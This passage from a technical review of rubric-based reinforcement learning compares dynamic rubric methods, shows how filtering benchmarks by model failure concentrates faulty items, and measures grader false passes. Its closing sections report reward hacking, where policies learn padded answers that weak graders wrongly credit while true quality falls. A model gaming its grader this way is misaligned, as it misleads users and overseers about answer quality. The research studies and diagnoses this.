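Both pairwise versions beat the static rubric on every measure here. In the last row, the win rate rises by 8.6 points, but by only 2.4 when AlpacaEval corrects for length, so longer answers may explain much of the increase. The 1.9-point gain on GPQA is about four of its 198 questions.

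The second row helps separate the effect of adding criteria from the effect of updating them as the policy trains. Its extra criteria come from the starting model's answers, so they don't respond to anything the policy learns, but they still account for 1.7 of the 2.3 points gained on the expert rubrics. On AlpacaEval and GPQA, pairs did much better than single answers. How much the two models in a pair differ seems to matter little, since the previous step's policy, which is almost identical to the current one, worked about as well as the starting model.

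### Keeping a pool of criteria that separate the answers

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) kept a pool of criteria across visits to the same prompt. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write long reports with citations. For this task, a rubric written from memory may lack facts that the policy later finds.

Before training, GPT-4.1 uses web search results to write initial criteria for most prompts, and these stay for the whole run. At each training step, it reads the current answers and the material retrieved for them, then adds positive criteria that reward strengths or new facts the rubric doesn't yet cover, and negative criteria that penalize bad habits, such as copying passages word for word to make the citations look accurate. After the grader has scored the answers, the method discards every added criterion that gave all of them the same score.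 It ranks the remaining added criteria by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps a fixed number of those with the highest.

Without the added criteria, the model's average over three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened during the run. Basing the initial rubric on a web search also helped. In a shorter test with only static rubrics, it led to an average of 56.7 over four benchmarks, compared with 55.6 when a model wrote the criteria from memory. The method also worked without a stronger model. When Qwen3-8B, the starting model, both wrote the criteria and graded the answers, the average rose by 4.4 points in 1,000 steps, compared with 5.7 with the GPT models.

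Ranking by standard deviation favors criteria that split a group of answers evenly. A pass-or-fail criterion has a standard deviation of 0.50 if four of eight answers fail it, and 0.33 if only one does. A style criterion that half the answers fail will therefore outrank an equally weighted criterion for a safety warning that only one answer omits. A criterion that the grader judges at random also tends to rank near the top. The permanent criteria limit the first problem, provided the initial rubric included the safety warning.

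### Replacing only saturated criteria

The pool can also drop a criterion that still separates some answers, because a newer one separates them more. In *RARE*, Tian and colleagues avoid this by changing a criterion only when all eight answers in the group get its maximum score. They keep a criterion that all answers fail, since it may describe something the policy still has to learn.

GPT-5.4 selects up to three eligible criteria and replaces each with one that checks for a difference between the eight answers that the rest of the rubric doesn't capture. Each replacement has the same maximum score as the original, so the relative weights of the criteria don't change. The grader then scores the same eight answers on the new criteria, and the policy update uses those scores. The revised rubric is kept for when the prompt appears again.

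The main test was writing video scripts from a short creative brief. In one case, all eight scripts covered everything in the brief and got full marks on that criterion. The replacement criterion was whether the story's events made causal sense. One script kept full marks because its final reveal explained the earlier clues. Another got zero because it revealed the ghost to be a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

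Tian and colleagues compared three kinds of replacement criteria. A positive criterion rewards a desired quality. A negative criterion gives full marks to an answer that avoids a flaw seen in the current answers, and fewer marks the worse the flaw is. The mixed version uses both. The table gives average script quality out of 100 over four training runs. Some criteria opened headroom in the first pass through the data and were reused unchanged in the second. The last column shows how many of these gave all eight answers full marks in the second pass.

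| Replacements | Script quality | Updates that opened headroom | Updates that restored variance | Saturated again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (static) | 71.98 | – | – | – |
| Positive | 73.96 | 68.5% | 67.5% | 34.1% |
| Mixed | 74.63 | 77.9% | 76.4% | 36.3% |
| Negative | 75.80 | 80.0% | 78.2% | 24.5% |

Targeting flaws gave the largest gain, 3.82 points over static rubrics. A flaw can be fixed in many ways, whereas naming a desired quality may lead the policy to add the same feature to every script. *RubricHub* reports that subtracting points for mistakes lowered results, but the negative criteria in *RARE* have positive weights and several score levels, so the findings don't necessarily conflict.

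GPT-5.4 wrote the replacements and also graded the final scripts, so its biases could have inflated the gain. Human ratings make this less likely. Five doctoral students in computer science compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which method had produced them, and each pair received three ratings. The majority preferred the negative version in 38 pairs and the static version in 13, while the other nine were ties or unresolved. However, the raters weren't screenwriters. The gains on other tasks were also smaller. On WritingBench, a writing test scored from 1 to 10, the average rose from 8.26 to 8.34 in a single run.

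Tian and colleagues also tried a version in which all prompts for one type of video share a rubric, which the method revises five times during training. This version scored 1.08 points higher than its own static baseline. To isolate the effect of a revision more cleanly, the team copied the policy at the first revision and trained one copy with the old rubric and one with the new, keeping everything else the same. The copy with the new rubric led by 0.12 points after five steps and by 0.79 after twenty.

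It is less clear that the replaced criteria were exhausted. The team later sampled fresh answers to 939 prompts, covering 940 updates, and scored them on both the old and new criteria.

| When the policy wrote the answers | Old criteria leave headroom | New criteria leave headroom |
|---|---|---|
| At the replacement | 0% | 73.2% |
| End of the first pass | 44.0% | 53.4% |
| End of training | 33.7% | 43.4% |

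The new criteria look far better than the old ones on the answers that triggered the replacement, but the old ones are at zero there only because the method selected them for giving full marks. On fresh answers, the advantage shrinks to about 10 points. Regression to the mean makes these criteria look more saturated than they are, just as it makes hard subsets look harder than they are. If the policy meets a criterion nine times in ten, eight independent answers will all meet it 43% of the time. Requiring full marks in two or three successive groups of answers would prevent many premature replacements.

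### Training the rubric writer with the policy

The methods described so far don't train the rubric writer. Three other projects train it alongside the policy, which requires a reward for good rubrics. Rewarding the writer only for spreading out the scores would teach it to find any difference, however trivial, so each project also ties the reward to something else.

**Physicians' rubrics.** Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, train two small sets of additional weights on one base model, one for answering and one for writing rubrics. At each step, the model writes four answers and four rubrics per prompt, and a grader scores every answer on every rubric. An answer's reward is its average over the four rubrics. A rubric's reward has four equal parts:

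- how widely it spreads the answers' scores;
- how much its criteria differ from each other in meaning;
- how closely it resembles the physicians' rubric for the same prompt;
- how much the policy's answers improve, on the physicians' rubric, when the policy revises them using the new rubric.

The team trained on 4,000 HealthBench conversations and tested on HealthBench Hard. Each entry in the table is the average number of points per answer from one run.

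| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 13.0 | 18.5 |
| Physicians' rubrics, static | 15.8 | 20.5 |
| OnlineRubrics, as adapted by the team | 5.9 | 20.2 |
| EvoRubrics | 20.8 | 23.0 |

Training on physicians' rubrics did worse than the full method, which is surprising because the test is also graded with physicians' rubrics. Training the writer explains only part of the gap. The smaller model earned 27.8% of the available points after training on the static rubrics and 36.6% with the full method. It earned between 29.1% and 34.5% when the team removed some or all of the writer's reward, so even an untrained writer beat the physicians' rubrics. Ding and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from criteria it wrote itself. Averaging over four rubrics may also have helped, because it gives finer differences between answers and reduces the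 effect of any one grading error.

The reward for spread can't detect a reversed weight, because a standard deviation doesn't depend on which answers score higher. In one published example, for a question about warning signs in severe throat swelling, the writer subtracted 6 points from answers that clearly explain when to seek emergency care and 7 from those that list specific signs such as noisy breathing. Another criterion in the same rubric added 8 points for examples of warning signs.

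Sheng and colleagues reward a model's reasoning in mathematics as well as its final answer. The model writes criteria for its own reasoning, such as avoiding irrelevant detours, and a separate fixed model judges whether the reasoning meets them. A criterion counts only if its verdicts vary and have a correlation above 0.2 with reaching the correct answer. The model's reward for writing criteria is the share that pass this test.

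Across seven benchmarks, this method raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter model by 1.3 points over training on correct answers alone, and the score of a 4-billion-parameter model by 0.9. Without the writer's reward, the model met its own criteria increasingly often, but the criteria became no better at predicting correct answers. When the writer was rewarded, the criteria's correlation with correctness rose and the reward for reasoning fell. The method requires answers that a program can check.

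RACE, a method from Chen and colleagues, trains one Qwen3-8B model in alternating phases, first as policy and then as rubric writer. It sorts each group of eight answers into one of three kinds. If the rewards have a useful spread, it uses the group to update the policy. If the rewards are tied or nearly tied and the answers are too alike, it ignores the group. If the rewards are tied or nearly tied but the answers vary, it saves the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to train the rubric writer. Training switches to the rubric writer when too many groups have high, nearly equal rewards, and switches back when the writer stops improving.

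RACE averaged 73.0 over eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM, which switches phases every 50 steps, and 71.0 for static rubrics written by GPT-4.1. Updating the policy on all groups lowered RACE's average to 70.8. Exact ties add nothing to a GRPO update, so the drop presumably came from near ties, where rescaling magnifies noise. The benchmarks cover mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge, so they provide little evidence about performance on long expert answers.

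The weak point of RACE is that it relies on the old rubric to decide which of the two saved answers is better, even though it saved the pair because that rubric could barely separate them. If the old rubric scored them equally, a fixed tie-breaking rule decides. The writer earns a reward for widening the score gap in favor of the answer ranked higher, so a new rubric that correctly reverses the order gets a negative reward.

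### Why dynamic rubrics win in some tests and lose in others

OnlineRubrics, DR Tulu's pool, *RARE*, *EvoRubrics* and RACE all beat static rubrics in their developers' own experiments. In other teams' experiments, several dynamic methods did not:

| Tested by | Dynamic method | Static rubric | Dynamic method's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and colleagues | OnlineRubrics (their own), AlpacaEval | 46.4 | 55.0 |
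| Ding and colleagues | OnlineRubrics, 4B model | 15.8 | 5.9 |
| Ding and colleagues | OnlineRubrics, 8B model | 20.5 | 20.2 |
| Tian and colleagues | DR Tulu's pool | 72.0 | 70.4 |
| Tian and colleagues | Meta Policy Optimization, which revises a shared rubric | 72.8 | 71.6 |
| Chen and colleagues | Sheng and colleagues' method | 71.0 | 68.6 |

The task may explain some of this. DR Tulu's pool benefits from facts the policy discovers while searching, and a video script has no such facts. The initial rubrics for scripts also came from comparing the starting policy's answers, so they already contained the kind of criteria such comparisons produce. But *RARE* gained 3.8 points on the same scripts with the same model writing the criteria, so there were still useful criteria to find.

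The loss more likely came from changes made in adapting the methods. OnlineRubrics normally discards its added criteria after each step, while the version in *EvoRubrics* keeps them in a growing pool. If each prompt had its own pool, the added criteria would never have been reused, because the experiment made only one pass through the data. If all prompts shared a pool, the grader would have judged answers about one patient on criteria written for another. The loss was also large at 4 billion parameters but almost zero at 8 billion. With only one run of each, it is weak evidence against the original method.

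Tian and colleagues' explanation is that dynamic methods can remove criteria that still work. This could apply to Meta Policy Optimization, which merges its refinements into the shared rubric. It fits DR Tulu's pool less well, because their version of it can remove only criteria added after the initial set.

Crowding out seems more plausible for the pool. The initial script rubrics had three to eight criteria, and the adapted method could add up to ten more, five from the pool and five new. GRPO's rescaling removes the effect of the total number of points but not of the balance between criteria, so the added criteria could easily dominate the update. By contrast, OnlineRubrics added about eight criteria to human rubrics that averaged 10 or 18, and *RARE* keeps the balance fixed.

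The choice of judge also matters, though it can't explain all the results. In the script experiment, GPT-5.4 both wrote the criteria for every method and graded the scripts, so a bias toward its own preferences would have helped all the methods. But it graded on twelve general qualities, such as pacing and consistency, which may favor general criteria over ones that fit a single brief. Among the static baselines, a rubric shared by all prompts of one type beat individual rubrics by 0.83 points. OnlineRubrics, in contrast, had its largest gain on a test of overall preference, which favors longer responses.

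Developers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than a rival's, which could easily account for differences of one or two points. The results therefore don't support a ranking of the methods. They suggest keeping the original criteria's share of the reward unchanged when adding new ones. The experiment with two copies of one policy is a better model for future tests than comparing adapted rival methods again.

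### When criteria follow the policy

A model that writes criteria by comparing current answers can only reward what some of those answers already do. If all eight answers to the headache prompt fail to recommend imaging, comparing them won't reveal the omission. The criteria can also drift. Suppose five of the eight answers open with a sentence of sympathy. The model turns this into a criterion, training spreads the habit to every answer, the criterion saturates, and the next comparison finds another habit. The rubric keeps separating answers and the policy keeps changing, but the patient may be no better off.

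OnlineRubrics is vulnerable to this because its instructions forbid the model from adding criteria from its own knowledge. The human criteria remain in every update, which limits how far the policy can stray. DR Tulu's web searches add facts that none of the answers contained.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes how criteria changed in EvoLM, where the policy also writes the rubrics. Early in training, a criterion might be mathematical accuracy. Later criteria were as specific as "The answer is 144, derived from perimeter 48". Specific criteria like this are easier to grade and probably separate the answers better. But if the policy has settled on a wrong answer, the rubric it writes may require that answer.

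The survey also describes semantic drift, in which a criterion's meaning changes while its wording stays the same. It proposes measuring this drift as one minus the correlation between current verdicts on a criterion and those from the start of training. Nobody has yet validated the measure. On a fixed set of answers, it would detect a change in the grader, but not a policy that has learned to satisfy a criterion's wording without serving its purpose.

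*EvoRubrics* tests the method without the physicians' rubrics, so that the writer's reward depends only on the model's own rubrics. On HealthBench Hard, the smaller model still scored 18.9 points, more than with static physicians' rubrics. On a second medical benchmark, it scored 11.3, below both the full method (16.4) and the original model before training (15.1). Its score for general conversation also fell. The policy had apparently become better at one kind of medical question and worse at much else, though training on static physicians' rubrics had a similar effect.

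The rubric writer was already better than the original model at judging safety questions before this training began. The fine-tuned version it started from scored 57.5% on them, compared with 28.8% for the original. Training without the physicians' rubrics left accuracy at 53.8%, and training with them lowered it to 35.0%. Ding and colleagues see the 53.8% as a further sign that the writer drifted toward the safety concerns in its medical training data, but its accuracy was no higher than when training began.

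Drift is hard to see in the reward because the reward now depends on both the policy and the rubric. In Sheng and colleagues' experiment, the reward for reasoning fell while accuracy improved. Shao and colleagues found that the runs with the highest training reward didn't always do best on outside benchmarks. *HarnessRL* (2026) separates the two influences by keeping the policy fixed and scoring one recorded group of answers with both the current and the proposed rubric. Any difference must then come from the rubric or from inconsistent grading. This comparison shows how a revision changes the scores, but not whether the revision is an improvement. To judge that, a developer needs a measure that stays the same across revisions. Rezaei and colleagues, for example, tested their policies throughout training on held-out prompts with purely human rubrics.

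### Forgetting what the rubric no longer asks for

A policy may stop meeting a requirement once its criterion is removed. In the headache example, all eight answers recommend urgent imaging, so *RARE*'s rule would allow replacing the imaging criterion with, for example, a check on the order of the advice. The rubric would then not penalize a later policy that stopped recommending imaging.

Tian and colleagues checked for forgetting in fresh answers to the 939 prompts. The share of answers that still got full marks on every criterion the method had replaced for that prompt was 86.6% at the end of the first pass and 90.4% by the end of training. The rise suggests that the policy was not steadily forgetting the old requirements, perhaps because a script with a sound plot usually covers the brief as well. But about one answer in ten still failed a requirement that all eight earlier answers had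 met. Some of these failures must be regression to the mean, and we can't tell how many were forgetting without a comparison run that kept the old criteria. The average also doesn't show which requirements the policy lost, and a missing instruction to call an ambulance matters much more than a missed plot element.

One reason to keep saturated criteria is that they still penalize an answer that fails them. A criterion that every answer meets has no effect on a GRPO update, so it doesn't interfere with new criteria. Once one answer fails it, the criterion lowers that answer's score relative to the rest. If nothing else separates the group of eight, the failing answer gets an advantage of −2.65, as in the earlier table. The drawback is that saturated criteria must still be graded. OnlineRubrics and DR Tulu keep their original criteria, but *RARE* gives up this protection by holding the number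 of criteria fixed.

Leaving a criterion out for one group is also much safer than deleting it. *DRACO* (2026), a method for training agents that use tools, drops a criterion from the reward when nearly every group passes it. In its static comparison set of 21 criteria, the one that almost always passed was "Uses allowed tools only", which the untrained policy failed in 2.8% of attempts. If those failures were spread evenly, one in five groups of eight attempts would still contain a violation. A rule that permanently deleted the criterion after the first group without a violation would usually do so long before the policy stopped breaking it.

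*AMARIS* (2026) stores its analyses of past answers and rubric changes and searches them before each revision. It raises the standard only if they show that the model has mastered the easier requirement. When an unwanted behavior appears, it checks whether the same behavior has occurred before. *MetaRubric* (2026) can reword an ambiguous criterion instead of deleting it, preserving its core meaning.

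A record also makes it possible to undo a mistake. In one run of *HarnessRL* on a chemistry question, the system added two criteria about coupling chemistry at step 30 and deleted one about the name of the reaction at step 130. It restored both coupling-chemistry criteria at step 260, then lowered their weight at step 280. Meanwhile, the policy had trained on a rubric that the system later judged incomplete.

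## Telling real headroom from faulty criteria and grading errors

A low score can mean that the answer is poor, the rubric is wrong, or the grader misread the answer. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an expert re-grading of physics benchmarks, sorts apparent failures into these three categories and counts only poor answers as evidence about the model.

Headroom looks larger than it is when a good answer loses marks because a criterion is wrong or impossible to meet (a false failure). It looks smaller than it is when the grader credits a poor answer with meeting a criterion that it doesn't meet (a false pass).

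A wrong criterion can stay in a rubric for a long time before it does harm. Suppose the rubric for the headache prompt requires advice to take aspirin, which could be dangerous if the patient has a bleed in the brain. While all eight answers leave aspirin out, the criterion adds apparent headroom but has no effect on the update. If one answer then recommends aspirin and the group is otherwise tied, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, and training pushes the policy toward it.

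### Why selecting for failure collects faulty items

Suppose 50 of 1,000 items are faulty, and a model fails 80% of the faulty items and 10% of the sound ones. A developer who keeps only the items the model fails gets 40 faulty items and 95 sound ones. Filtering alone has raised the faulty share from 5% to about 30%. The table shows how this share changes as models get better at the sound items.

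| Sound items the model fails | Sound items kept | Faulty items kept | Faulty share of the selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 40 | 8% |
| 10% | 95 | 40 | 30% |
| 2% | 19 | 40 | 68% |
| 0.5% | about 5 | 40 | 89% |

In general,

odds of a fault after selection = odds before × (failure rate on faulty items / failure rate on sound items)

As models improve, they lose fewer points overall, but the number lost to faulty criteria and grading errors barely changes. These errors therefore account for a larger share of the headroom left late in a dataset's life. That makes this headroom the least trustworthy, and it may partly explain why scores on HealthBench Hard stopped rising.

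Requiring several models to fail an item makes this worse. If three models each failed 10% of the 950 sound items independently, all three would fail only about one of them, along with the same 40 faulty items. Real models' failures overlap, so the effect is weaker in practice.

### Audits of datasets filtered by model failure

The best-known case is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 academic questions with short, checkable answers. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how its organizers collected them. Contributors tested each question on several leading models. All of the models had to answer an exact-answer question incorrectly, or all but one if the question was multiple-choice. About 13,000 questions from more than 70,000 attempts went on to human review, and the best received prizes from a $500,000 fund. According to *Humanity's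 Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), reviewers did not have to verify a solution if this would take more than five minutes.

A filter that keeps questions the models fail is more likely to keep a question with a wrong answer key than one with a correct key. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key, and the models failed 80% of those, questions with wrong keys would have made up 22% of the questions sent to reviewers.

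Published estimates of the final error rate are close to that. The organizers had students from leading US universities solve samples of 200 questions, and discussed each disagreement with the students and the question's author until they agreed. After two rounds and some clean-up, they estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public set. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers* reports that FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for science, used human reviewers and AI analysis to check the chemistry and biology answers, and found that the published literature contradicted about 29% of them or showed them to be misleading.

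The organizers replied that much of the gap comes from how disagreement is counted. On a health-focused subset, they found 18% disagreement when several reviewers and the author discussed each case, and 25% when a single dissenting reviewer was enough. They also argued that some questions are based on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can't look up. Some reviewers, they added, had looked for the best answer overall when the task was to choose the most plausible option. These are reasonable objections, but even 15.4% is a lot for a test on which leading models scored under 10% at its release.

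In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left the remaining 689 as uncertain. For each repair, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and another group of experts chose between them or combined them. Some repaired questions had errors only in the explanation, which do not affect scores.

GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 52.5% on the text-only questions whose wording or answer changed, and from 33.4% to 43.3% on all text-only questions. These gains are consistent with score-affecting corrections to about 26% of the questions. That would mean GPT-5.2 originally failed about 86% of the faulty questions and 60% of the others, so the 80% in the worked example is plausible. About a third of its original failures were on questions that needed correcting, but the corrections removed only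 15% of its headroom because it still got nearly half of the corrected questions wrong.

Some of that gain may be circular, because Zhai and colleagues also had leading models attempt each question eight times and used the results to help find and repair faults. Experts made the final decisions, but an expert may accept an answer too readily after seeing several models agree on it.

Unlike these audits, *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical exam questions, compares questions that models fail with questions they pass. In the study, Claude Opus 5.5 first chose its own answer to each question and then judged the official answer.

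| Questions | Number | Key wrong or outdated | Another answer equally defensible | Ambiguous or flawed | All faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve models right | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Four leading models disagree | 445 | 6 | 15 | 39 | 13% |
| All twelve models wrong | 107 | 19 | 22 | 24 | 61% |

The pattern matches the arithmetic, but the judge was a model. On 94 of the 107 questions in the bottom row, at least eight models had given the same answer, which differed from the key, and Opus chose that answer too on 45 of the 94. Some of these answers may be misconceptions that all the models share. Clinicians have not yet reviewed the flagged questions.

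Strong image recognition models show a similar result. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) tested 103 models and found that 42% to 48% of the errors made by the five most accurate were on images that appeared to be mislabeled.

SWE-bench Verified is a coding benchmark of 500 tasks that uses automated tests to decide whether a program works. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a second team rechecked every fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks. The tests for 35.5% of the audited tasks required particular implementation details and so rejected programs that worked. A rubric has the same fault when it accepts only the approach its author would have taken. The faulty tasks make up at least 16% of the whole benchmark, even though it was itself the product of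 an earlier human review. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken.

Models sometimes fail a question because it really is hard. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) rechecked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly in three statistics exams. It found two questions with incorrect answer keys, both in the same high-school exam. The other questions were hard, depended on an image or referred to another question that the model had not seen.

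### Faulty criteria in medical rubrics

A rubric can be wrong in more places than an answer key because each criterion can be faulty. If each criterion had a 5% chance of being faulty, independently of the others, 64% of rubrics with 20 criteria would contain at least one fault. It therefore makes more sense to audit individual criteria than whole items. No published study seems to compare the share of faulty criteria in a hard subset of rubrics with the share in the full dataset, but two studies have examined HealthBench criteria.

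*Position* (2026), which argues that medical AI neglects treatment outcomes, compares the criteria of HealthBench Professional with clinical guidelines. Of 985 clinical criteria, 881 (89%) had direct support in a guideline, 67 had none and 28 contradicted it. For the other nine, the guideline noted a lack of consensus or evidence. A language model did most of the matching, with manual checks. A criterion that no guideline mentions may still be good medicine, so the main concern is the 28 that contradict one. They are under 3% of the total, but if a future model met 95% of the other clinical criteria and none of these 28, they would account for 37% of its failures.

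Physicians who reviewed *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, flagged 67 items, and about a third of the problems came from the original criteria. For example, the rubric for a 50-year-old who asks which cancer screenings to have awards 7 points for listing other checks, such as blood pressure and hearing, but also penalizes straying from the question. No answer can score full marks, so part of the headroom on this item is permanent.

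Deciding whether the model or the criterion is at fault can be much harder. Ismail and colleagues kept five clinical scenarios because three leading models averaged under 0.60 on them. The scenarios contain 108 criteria with the top weight of 5. All three models failed 55 of these, 33 of which belong to the scenario on pre-eclampsia and asthma. If the models had failed independently at their actual rates, all three would have failed about 29. The models therefore tended to fail the same criteria, but either a shared weakness or faulty criteria would produce this overlap.

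Ismail and colleagues emphasize an inversion of clinical priority, in which models met 80% to 90% of the least important criteria but only 32% to 42% of the critical ones. Selecting scenarios with average scores below 0.60 helped produce this gap. Critical criteria carry 70% of the total weight, so a scenario could hardly average that low unless models missed many of them. The contrast also depends on only 11 criteria with weights of 1 or 2, and pass rates show no consistent decline across weights 3, 4 and 5.

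Some of the misses look like real errors. In the digoxin scenario, a blood marker of heart strain had fallen from 1,240 to 680, and no model used this as evidence against ongoing fluid overload. The figures were in the prompt, so another doctor could easily confirm that a good answer should have used them. The labetalol criterion is harder to judge. To support it, Ismail and colleagues cite a study in which 18.5% of women with both pre-eclampsia and asthma received intravenous labetalol while in hospital to give birth. This shows that doctors sometimes accept the risk, but not that an answer recommending a different drug is poor.

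The best evidence would come from other obstetricians answering the prompt without seeing the rubric. If they also left out most of the 33 criteria, the rubric would be measuring how closely an answer matches one clinician's. If they included them, the models' omissions would be real failures. An easier test is to state the missed criteria in the prompt, as *RuACT* did. If models then met the criteria, that would show they are able to, but not that a good answer needs to meet them.

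The published checks don't settle whether the headroom is real or comes from faulty criteria or grading errors. A second clinician reviewed each rubric, but each verdict on an answer comes from one expert. Automated graders agreed with 93% to 95% of these verdicts, but they applied the same criteria, so their agreement doesn't show that the criteria are sound.

### Credit for content that is not there

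False passes are harder to notice because nobody investigates an answer that scored well. *MetaRubric* describes a patient who asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether this varies by region. One criterion requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader marks the criterion as met.

To see how common this is, *MetaRubric* took 1,000 answers written during training that had earned credit on a criterion, and had GPT-5.5 edit each in two ways. One edit removed everything the criterion asked for and left the generic statements, and the other did the reverse. The graders then scored the edited answers.

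| Grader | Credit kept after removing the required content | Credit kept after removing generic statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Answers lost more credit when the required content was removed than when padding was removed, but both graders still gave credit in most cases. Some of the 1,000 awards may have been false from the start, leaving nothing relevant to delete, but those would still be grading errors. GPT-5.5 may also have missed traces of the required content in other answers, but this would have to be true of most answers to explain the result.

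The team also trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with each of these graders. A panel of three stronger models scored the policy on separate prompts and counted a criterion as met only if all three agreed. Training reward rose while the panel's scores fell.

When a grader passes an answer that fails a criterion, the error can reverse the direction of a training update. Suppose four answers to the headache prompt recommend imaging and warn against driving, but use jargon, so they deserve 0.8. The other four use plain language and warn against driving, but say only that some headaches need tests, so they deserve 0.5. With correct grading, the first four get an advantage of +1 and the other four get −1. If the grader accepts the vague remark about tests as a recommendation for imaging, the second four score 1.0 and all eight advantages change sign.

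False passes can also make a criterion look saturated when it isn't. A method such as *RARE*, which replaces criteria that all eight answers appear to meet, could then discard a requirement that the policy has never learned to meet.

### Repairing a criterion and raising the standard

*MetaRubric* tries to fix both the grading and the wording. The grader gives three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts, so a confident but empty answer can no longer earn full credit. A small model must also answer factual questions using only the policy's answer, which tests whether that answer contains the information.

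Between stages of training, another model rewrites ambiguous criteria. It might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". The system accepts a revision only if it brings the grader's verdicts closer to those of a reference panel on held-out answers and a separate review confirms that it preserves the original requirement. By the end of one run, the system had revised 45.2% of 10,448 HealthBench criteria, and the average criterion had grown from 41 words to 46. The method also shifts weight toward types of criteria that the policy often fails, within limits that prevent minor requirements from outweighing essential ones.

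The table shows scores on the accuracy criteria of HealthBench Hard.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-e2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.83 | 4.24 | 11.23 |
| GRPO | 10.56 | 7.15 | 13.07 |
| Dr. GRPO | 13.28 | 9.72 | 14.94 |
| *MetaRubric* | 13.02 | 10.34 | 15.68 |

*MetaRubric* beat ordinary GRPO by 2.5 to 3.2 points. But Dr. GRPO, which changes only how rewards become updates, achieved most of that gain and did slightly better on the smallest Qwen model. On PubMedQA, a test with fixed answers, *MetaRubric* led GRPO by 6 to 20 points and the best alternative by 0.2 to 1.8. Each result comes from a single run.

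Freezing both the wording and the weights lowered the Qwen3-4B score from 13.02 to 9.85, so the revisions seem to matter. Yet a new policy trained on the finished rubrics reached only 9.04, less than GRPO achieved with the rubrics it was given. The team concludes that the revisions help because they follow the policy's errors as they change. If so, the revisions are less permanent than the rules for accepting them suggest. The final weights, which suit a policy late in training, may also be wrong for a policy just starting to train.

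Repairing a criterion differs from raising the standard. If the expert always meant that the answer should recommend imaging, changing "discusses imaging" to "recommends imaging" repairs the criterion so that it matches what the expert meant. Adding "within an hour" raises the standard, because it is a new requirement. Both changes can lower scores and open headroom, but only the repair shows that the headroom already existed. A repair can also raise scores when it removes a false failure.

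When reporting progress, a developer should separate real headroom from faulty criteria and grading errors. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) offers a rule for decision benchmarks. If the question and its source material stay the same, developers can regrade the old answers with a corrected key or scorer and report scores under both versions. If the correction adds missing information to the prompt, models have to answer again. If it specifies a new objective, it creates a different task. Under this rule, a developer could rescore stored answers after rewording a criterion, but would need new answers after adding the patient's country to a prompt. The developer could also rescore stored answers against a more demanding criterion, but the resulting drop would reflect the new standard, not an error in the old scores.

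### Grader failures and gaps in the rubric

Even perfect grading of sound criteria can reward a bad answer if the rubric leaves something out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate this problem from grader failure. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on machine-written rubrics from *RubricHub*, with GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader in some runs and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the graders' verdicts.

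Every 25 steps, the team calculated the weighted share of criteria that all three panel members rejected, among those for which the policy had just begun to earn credit. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end.

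Before training, only 10.3% of the weak grader's medical verdicts were false passes by the panel's majority vote. The share is much higher among new credits because training for reward favors responses that the grader wrongly passes. Faulty failures build up in a hard subset in the same way, since its items are selected for failure.

The 53,447 wrongly credited cases fall into three groups. In 36.0%, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In 34.6%, the grader credited something the answer did not state. In 29.4%, the answer covered the general topic or a related idea, but not the specific point. The strong grader made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria should therefore help whichever grader a developer uses, and it also gives a finer training signal. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking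 in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes the study for not examining what makes graders vulnerable, and proposes giving a grader known biases to see how the policy learns to exploit them.

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for gaps in the rubric by having the panel of three models compare answers from before and after training with the strong grader. The panel chose the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it was given the medical rubrics, but chose the untrained policy's answer on 78.4% when it wasn't. On a 7-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

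The rubrics' structure may explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. A policy can therefore gain a lot by adding material and lose little if some of it is wrong. The physicians' rubrics in HealthBench are less lopsided, at 76.1% and 22.5%. This explanation rests on correlations, and no human experts compared the answers. But *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) also finds that HealthBench is less able to distinguish some types of error.

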